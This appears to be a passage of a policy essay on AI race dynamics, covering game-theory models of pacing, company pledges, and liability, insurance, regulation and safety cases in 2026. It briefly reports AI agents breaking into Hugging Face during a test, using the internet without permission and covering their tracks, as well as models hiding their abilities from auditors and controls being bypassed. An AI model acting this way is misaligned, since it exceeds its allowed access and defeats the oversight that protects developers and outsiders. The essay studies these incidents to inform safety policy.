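The cutoffs come from the later profits a firm gives up by pacing briefly. If both firms slow down, each gives up profits at the rate (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival is also less advanced than it would have been. If a leading firm slows down alone, it gives up profits at the rate (1 − g)α. In both cases, a firm that slows down avoids the hazard h while it stays at the threshold.

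Knowing only α − β isn't enough to tell whether racing is an equilibrium, because the upper cutoff depends on α itself. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, racing and pacing are both equilibria at a hazard of 0.15. If α is 0.25 and β is 0.05, the difference is still 0.2, but the upper cutoff falls to 0.125, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15.

The middle range is the most interesting, because the firms could end up in either equilibrium. With α at 0.5, β at 0.3 and h at 0.15, the formulas give these values to a firm that has to choose a speed forever:

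| | Rival paces forever | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces forever | 5 | 2 |
| Firm races forever | 10 | 4 |

Each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer the 5 they each get when both pace to the 4 they each get when both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. But a firm that can see its rival start to race will start racing too, so a firm that breaks away from joint pacing gets 4, not 10. Each firm therefore has a reason to keep pacing as long as it expects the other to respond. If each expects the other to race regardless, both will race, and neither can do better by slowing down alone.

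*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, another forum post, reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler game in which each side either builds superintelligent AI or doesn't. If W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from a disaster, building alone is worse than a joint pause when the chance of disaster is above W ÷ (W + D). That threshold is only 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. Above it, each side would pause if it were sure the other would, so the hard part is verifying that the other side has paused.

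### What makes pacing harder or easier

Firms may be able to hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm whose new capabilities earn money and create risk but become visible only after a delay. During the delay, the firm can race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival can't undo. In the example with h at 0.15, pacing remains an equilibrium if the delay is less than about 1.8 years. If h is 0.11, barely above the break-even point, the delay can be no longer than about four months. Real companies can hide progress for a long time. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that the company never meant to release.

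Fudenberg and Koh's result disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, but the two models differ in what competitors learn and how they can respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close the race is and can use that only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn whether a rival is keeping to the pace and can punish it for speeding up. Outside inspection of companies' internal models would provide more of the second kind of information, though it would also show companies who was close behind them.

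In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader may slow down to let it. That gives up the leader's advantage, so the bigger its lead, the less willing it is to slow down. With the same figures and a hazard of 0.15, a leader at the threshold would rather race if its lead is worth more than about 11 months of full-speed development. Armstrong and colleagues conclude the opposite, that a bigger lead makes a team safer, because in their model the leader only needs to finish first, by any margin.

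Faster safety research favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, joint pacing is worth 7.14, more than the 6.67 from racing at a hazard of 0.05. But racing is also still an equilibrium, because that hazard is below the upper cutoff, which is now 0.1. Better interpretability might therefore make pacing more profitable without guaranteeing that firms choose it.

Executives who fear for their own lives also have more reason to pace than Fudenberg and Koh calculate, because they count only lost profits. Suppose a decision-maker would also lose something worth X years of the firm's current profit in a disaster. At a hazard of 0.05, this adds X ÷ 7 to the expected loss from racing after discounting, so joint pacing is better if X is above about 12. Someone who values their own life and everyone else's might easily put X that high.

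But the firms also have to agree about the danger. A firm that cares only about profit and believes the hazard is 0.05 expects at least 6.67 from racing, whatever its rival does. It therefore won't settle for 5, even if its rival correctly believes the hazard is 0.15. So evidence that persuaded every firm that the hazard was high would encourage restraint, but firms that wrongly believed they understood their AI would be less likely to hold back.

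### How much a common rule might slow things down

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much faster companies develop AI when they race. Gan considers three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

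Three racing labs spend 50% on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint value, they would finish in 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

Only the 69 months and the 6% are results of the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the strength of competition that would make racing labs spend 50% on capability research. The exercise therefore shows how much real labs would have to want to win to race this fast, but not that they would.

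Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the smallest cut in cumulative hazard for which labs will accept another month of delay. Under a common rule, the hurdle is just the discount rate, 0.25% a month. For a racing lab it is:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. The first term is three times the discount rate because each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds. With κ at 7.5% a month and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A racing lab therefore refuses many delays that would be well worthwhile for the three labs together.

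The common rule makes an extreme cut to capability research, to 0.06% of computing power. The labs still finish eventually because their computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, they would take 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. The benefit also depends on how dangerous Gan assumes racing is. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the best common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, labs do not choose the assumed 50%, however strong the competition.

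One lab's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If a single lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction from binding all three labs. A small cut might not change rivals' behavior at all, because their response depends on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps. These results are less encouraging than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' view that a credible commitment by one firm should slow the others, though in both models rivals can respond to restraint with restraint.

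Labs respond to more safety research by going faster, which offsets part of the benefit. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of computing power, racing labs increase their capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, not to slow the race.

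Publishing every discovery immediately would work much better in the model. No lab could get ahead, so labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would read whatever they published.

One author built the model, using Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and checked the results himself. The model assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If dangerous systems remained dangerous afterwards, a slower takeoff would avoid less of the total risk than these figures suggest. The difference between 18 and 69 months is best read as an illustration of how large the effect of racing could be.

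### How the companies have behaved

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The models partly support a policy of pausing only with a significant lead. When a company is behind, the leader's system determines most of the risk, so pausing would put the company further behind for little benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower also races until it catches up, but companies that are level slow down together. If two level companies each waited for a significant lead, neither would pause, even if both would gain from pausing together. A company that did get far ahead would also have more to lose by letting the others catch up.

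Many employees wanted their companies to coordinate. In July 2026, 1,386 people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. The statement is evidence that concern about the race is widespread inside the industry, but most of the signatories don't decide how fast their companies develop AI.

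In September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported the idea. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

A company's public support for pacing is weak evidence that it will pace, because a firm that intends to race also wants its rivals to pace. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, a firm that races forever gets 10 if its rival keeps pacing and only 4 if its rival races. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits, which would give those companies another reason to support pacing. Their model can't test that warning because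 it has two firms and no others can enter.

Amodei's essay also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman pledged OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to accept the evaluators. These commitments are more informative than general support for a slower pace, because a company that lets outsiders see its internal models will find it harder to race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh cite embedded evaluators as one way to shorten the delay before rivals learn of a firm's progress.

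Evaluators can sustain an agreement not to race only if the companies want one. If every company thinks the hazard is low enough to make racing worthwhile, each will learn from the evaluators that the others are racing and will have no reason to stop.

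## Whether law, insurance and safety culture fill the gap

When companies have too little reason of their own to be careful, governments can fine them, courts can make them pay for the damage they cause, and insurers can charge them more if they are reckless. Societies have done all of this with factories, cars and aircraft, and many people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe expect the same methods to work again.

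### How other technologies became safe

Pinker supports this expectation with accident statistics. At the start of the twentieth century, Western societies tolerated what he calls shocking rates of death and mutilation in factories, homes and transport. Governments and engineers then used accident records to write regulations, add safety devices and change designs. Death rates from these accidents have fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, since their peaks in the first half of that century. He complains that people who predict an AI disaster write as if none of this had happened.

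LeCun makes a similar argument from aviation in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview he gave as Meta's chief AI scientist. Airliners became extremely safe through decades of careful engineering. He compares the fear that the first superintelligent system will escape as soon as someone turns it on to imagining that someone in 1960 built the first transatlantic jet and sent it across the ocean with a thousand people aboard and no test flight. He adds that almost anyone can think of ways for a jet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. On this view, a long list of ways for AI to go wrong is weak evidence that nobody can build a safe system.

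TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that led to today's aviation safety. A rough calculation shows how the toll could get that high. If investigators learn enough from each crash to remove 5% of the remaining danger, they need 59 crashes to cut the danger by 95%, and 90 to cut it by 99%. If each crash kills 150 people, the first 59 kill almost 9,000.

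Aviation could improve like this because even the worst crash left almost all of humanity alive to learn from it. Crashes and near misses were also common enough to show what tended to go wrong, and investigators could usually trace them to a cause. Most of the deaths in Pinker's figures came from similar accidents. Car crashes and falls from scaffolding, for example, happened so often that officials could soon tell whether a new rule was working. The figures are therefore good evidence about AI accidents that society can survive, that happen often and that can be traced to a cause, but weak evidence about a disaster that might happen only once.

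### Which AI accidents people could learn from

Everyday failures meet all three conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes a tool that the health software company Epic made to warn hospitals about sepsis. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis. Hospitals treat many patients with sepsis and find out who had it, so people could detect the failure and explain it.

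A single accident is sometimes enough to bring about new safety rules. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices collapsed within minutes, and regulators responded with new limits on trading, including circuit breakers that halt it. The crash was serious, but investigators still had records to study, and the government could still act on their findings.

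Institutions are much less able to respond to harm that is hard to trace. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts transport with social media. When a car's brakes fail, people can usually see that the product was to blame, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

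AI agents add a further difficulty because someone may need to stop them as well as work out what they did. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, AI scientist Joshua Joseph explains that to shut down a rogue agent, people have to trace the harm to it, find the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible for it, and have some way to force a shutdown. The agent might be running in a country where American authorities have no power. Joseph also expects swarms of agents that each seem fairly harmless to cause some harm, which would look more like the social media problem than a plane crash.

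If humans permanently lost control, the most important condition would not be met, because nobody could correct the mistake. Institutions would have to learn from smaller incidents instead, as airlines learn from near misses. The break-ins of 2026 gave them that chance without killing anyone. About two months after the attack on Hugging Face became public, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a new system for reporting such cases, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

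Near misses are useful only if they resemble the disaster people want to prevent. When two planes nearly collide, air traffic controllers learn how a collision could happen. An agent that breaks out clumsily to pass a test may show engineers how a more capable agent could break out, but a system that behaves well until it expects to win would produce no near misses. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a lesson about one model may not apply to the next. Aircraft engineers have this problem less because air behaves the same way with each new wing design.

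### How much time institutions have

The safety improvements Pinker describes took most of a century. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will also have decades to adapt to AI, because a new technology changes the world only after companies have turned it into products and organisations have learned to use them. Factory owners had electric motors for nearly 40 years before productivity rose much, because the large gains came only after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

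Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. They had studied about 50 cases where machine learning was used to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because people can check those more easily. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because companies could expand their tests only as fast as safety allowed. Waymo, which had a reputation as the most cautious company, came to lead the industry. Its rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

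Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the paperclip maximiser. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. They argue that its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone let it run a factory. A deceptive system might pass these early trials, but Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a system's internals. This response is less reassuring after the blind audits in which investigators couldn't reliably identify models that were hiding their abilities.

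They accept that companies sometimes race to cut safety. This happened in American meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation, where companies could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents. They argue that each race ended when regulation made the companies bear that cost. They also admit that their optimism could prove wrong if a company were so large that its mistake brought down civilisation before the company went out of business.

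Criminals don't have to wait for AI to spread through the economy. *AI as Normal Technology* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, points out that an attacker can do harm without the slow process of getting an organisation to adopt a new tool. Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to misuse is *resilience*, or defences that reduce the damage when something goes wrong. They would rather improve email filters and fix vulnerable software than try to build a model that nobody can use to write a fraudulent email, because the model can't tell whether an email is fraudulent or ordinary marketing. Resilience can also make more accidents survivable.

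The other group is the AI companies. The 2025 essay assumed that most of the risk comes from using AI widely, so how fast companies develop it matters much less. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, with no customers involved. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking.

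This is a large concession, because slow adoption gives regulators time to deal with harm from a product but no time to deal with harm from a company's own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor still think that much of their view has held up. When the agents' behaviour became public, the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a test of their view is whether that reaction changes how companies behave. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's main effects to take decades.

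They now want companies to be legally responsible for what their agents do. They also want more investment in *AI control*, which means restricting and monitoring an agent from outside rather than trying to give it better goals. They believe known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face but won't be enough for more capable agents unless companies improve them.

### Why a company that can't pay takes too little care

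Liability law makes people pay for harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, the victim has to show that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. Either rule can make a company consider harm to outsiders, if the victims can identify the company and it has the money to pay them.

A company whose assets are smaller than the harm it might do is *judgment-proof*, because a court can't collect more than the company owns. Suppose a company owns $10 billion and has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage. It could halve that chance by spending $400 million a year on precautions. These would prevent an average of $1 billion of damage a year, far more than they cost. But the company can't lose more than its $10 billion, so the precautions would save it an average of only $100 million a year, and it is better off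 financially without them.

Insurance can fix this or make it worse. The table shows what happens if the law requires the company to buy insurance at a premium equal to the average payout.

| Insurance | What the company saves each year by taking precautions | Would it spend the $400 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | No |
| $20 billion of cover, cheaper if it takes precautions | $300 million | No |
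| $100 billion of cover, cheaper if it takes precautions | $1 billion | Yes |
| $100 billion of cover, at the same price either way | Nothing | No |

The last row is an example of *moral hazard*, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay. Insurance therefore makes the company safer only if the cover is large enough and the insurer can tell whether the company is taking precautions.

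In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. He first considers how badly companies would behave without insurance, since insurers can't do much to improve companies that are already careful. He sees the most room for improvement in catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish companies for faulty products. Companies may take too little care because they couldn't pay for the damage, they expect a government bailout, they are racing for customers, their rivals would benefit from their safety research, or their founders are overconfident. Trout finds several of these problems among the leading AI developers.

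Whether insurers make companies safer depends on what they do. They can inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks, leave it to pay part of each loss or refuse to insure it. Some insurers have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information from courts.

For AI, Trout thinks a broad requirement to carry insurance would work badly. He wants a narrow one that covers only a few major developers and only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, a single specialised *mutual*, an insurer owned by the companies it insures, would provide all the cover. The law would forbid a company from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the company would then be insuring itself. He doesn't expect companies to set up a mutual unless the law makes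 them.

A single insurer makes sense when nobody knows the size of the risk. If one insurer puts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, the second will charge a tenth as much and get most of the customers, even if it is wrong. A mutual would also give each company a financial reason to object when another takes risks, because all of them would pay for any accident. But the companies might instead agree to tolerate one another's risks. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the subject, although the company did not fund the research.

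Neither liability nor insurance can do much about human extinction. Nobody would be left to sue, and an insurer, like its customers, can't lose more than it owns. An insurer might still make extinction less likely by insisting on precautions against smaller disasters with the same causes. But it would have little financial reason to ask for precautions that helped only against extinction.

### What the rules required at the end of 2026

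Regulators can require precautions before any damage occurs and inspect companies that no victim has sued. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026. The main rules for leading developers came from the European Union, individual states and a voluntary accord.

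| Rule | What the largest developers must do | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, which the European Commission could enforce against general-purpose models from August 2026 | Test their most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models itself | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also have a model withdrawn |
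| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | State officials receive the reports, and the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
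| White House accord of September 2026 | Set up internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor | The outside auditor | None |

A single fine under California's law would hardly affect Anthropic's finances, because the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its rate of sales from July to September 2026. The largest European fine, three per cent of a year's revenue, would be about $2 billion at that rate. Leaving idle all the computing power Anthropic has agreed to rent from SpaceX would waste the same amount in about three weeks, so a long pause could cost more than the fine. Losing the right to sell its model in Europe would hurt a company much more than a fine would.

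California's law also doesn't set a safety standard. Each company writes its own framework and can change it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. This stops a company from quietly ignoring its promises, but the company can still make weak ones. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A law like California's exposes that kind of change to public criticism but doesn't forbid it.

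The law also does not require companies to report every near miss. Its definition of a critical incident covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether the attack qualified as a critical incident. Aviation regulators would learn much less if airlines reported faults only after someone was hurt.

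The White House accord is the weakest of the four. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that six companies had signed it, but they face no legal penalty for breaking it. By Gan's calculation, its safety audits wouldn't slow the race even if the companies complied.

AI laws can also be blocked or weakened before they take effect. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee passed the bill with no votes against it. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with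 one that mainly requires companies to give notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said this removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The prospects for a federal law improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

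In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Trahan's version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones. This would extend the rules to work inside a laboratory, where the Hugging Face attack began. They also mention a plan by a group of business leaders to let the government block the deployment of catastrophically risky models and to write liability rules for AI. But the bill's Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and the president is a Republican. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says that both parties support safety rules for the most advanced models, but that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

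### What a safety case would add

Under most of these rules, a company describes its precautions and a regulator may act if something goes wrong. A *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, puts the burden of proof on the company. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Operators there must get the regulator to accept their safety case before they can start work.

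For a hacking test like OpenAI's, the main claim might be that the test will not harm anyone outside the company. The company could support this by arguing that the agents can't reach the internet, that staff would quickly notice if they did, and that the agents couldn't do much damage before someone stopped them. It would need evidence for each point, such as results from experts paid to try to break out.

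The advantage of a safety case like this one is that everyone can see which facts would make its argument fail. OpenAI's staff saw agents using the internet without permission more than six weeks before the attack. If permission to run the test had depended on a written claim that this discovery contradicted, OpenAI would have had to stop or produce a better argument. This would have worked only if the rule covered tests as well as releases, and if someone outside the company had learned what the staff saw.

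*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the main arguments a developer could make for the safety of an AI system: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. For much more powerful systems, a developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that people have reason to trust.

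The evidence from 2026 makes most of these arguments harder to make. Developers can no longer claim that their best models can't break into real companies. They can still argue that their controls would stop a system, but OpenAI found several ways around its own controls when it tested them in September. To argue that a system is trustworthy, developers need audits that can catch it if it conceals its aims, and nobody has shown that audits can do this reliably. A strict regulator might therefore reject many safety cases for the most capable systems. Under this approach, designers can't go ahead unless they understand their system well enough to show that it is safe, whatever their rivals are doing.

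A safety case is only as reliable as the people who write and check it. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, found that the safety case had been prepared carelessly and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. AI companies would pay the people who write their safety cases, and regulators may struggle to hire anyone who understands the systems as well as the companies do.

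### Whether regulation protects the largest companies

Rules that make AI safer could also make it harder for new companies to compete. A rule that costs $10 million a year to meet would take 2% of revenue from a company with sales of $500 million, but only about 0.015% from one as large as Anthropic. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, told the panel Keith describes that inconsistent state laws could especially burden small businesses. He used this to argue for a single national standard, which his larger members would presumably also favor.

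Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies that allow only a few companies to have powerful AI, such as requiring licences to build it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that such policies would concentrate the market and make society more fragile, because a flaw in one widely used model would affect everything built on it. Fewer outsiders would also have the access they need for safety research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits would be hard to enforce too, since the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium, and say that rival countries can match the best AI systems within months.

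The objection that regulation concentrates the market is strong against licences but much weaker against incident reports, which small companies could file at little expense. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection. Resilience and competition can also conflict with control of the most dangerous systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that openly releasing models, which they favour for now, could make a superintelligent system harder to contain if anyone built one. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more competitors lead to less safety work, which is another reason to accept some concentration.

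Lawmakers have mostly exempted smaller companies. California's law places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Utah's bill had the same threshold for its heaviest duties. This protects newcomers and still covers the most capable models, as long as only rich companies can afford to train them. As training gets cheaper, however, a small and careless developer could build a dangerous system without reaching the threshold. Lowering the threshold would bring that developer under the rules, along with many companies whose models pose no such danger.
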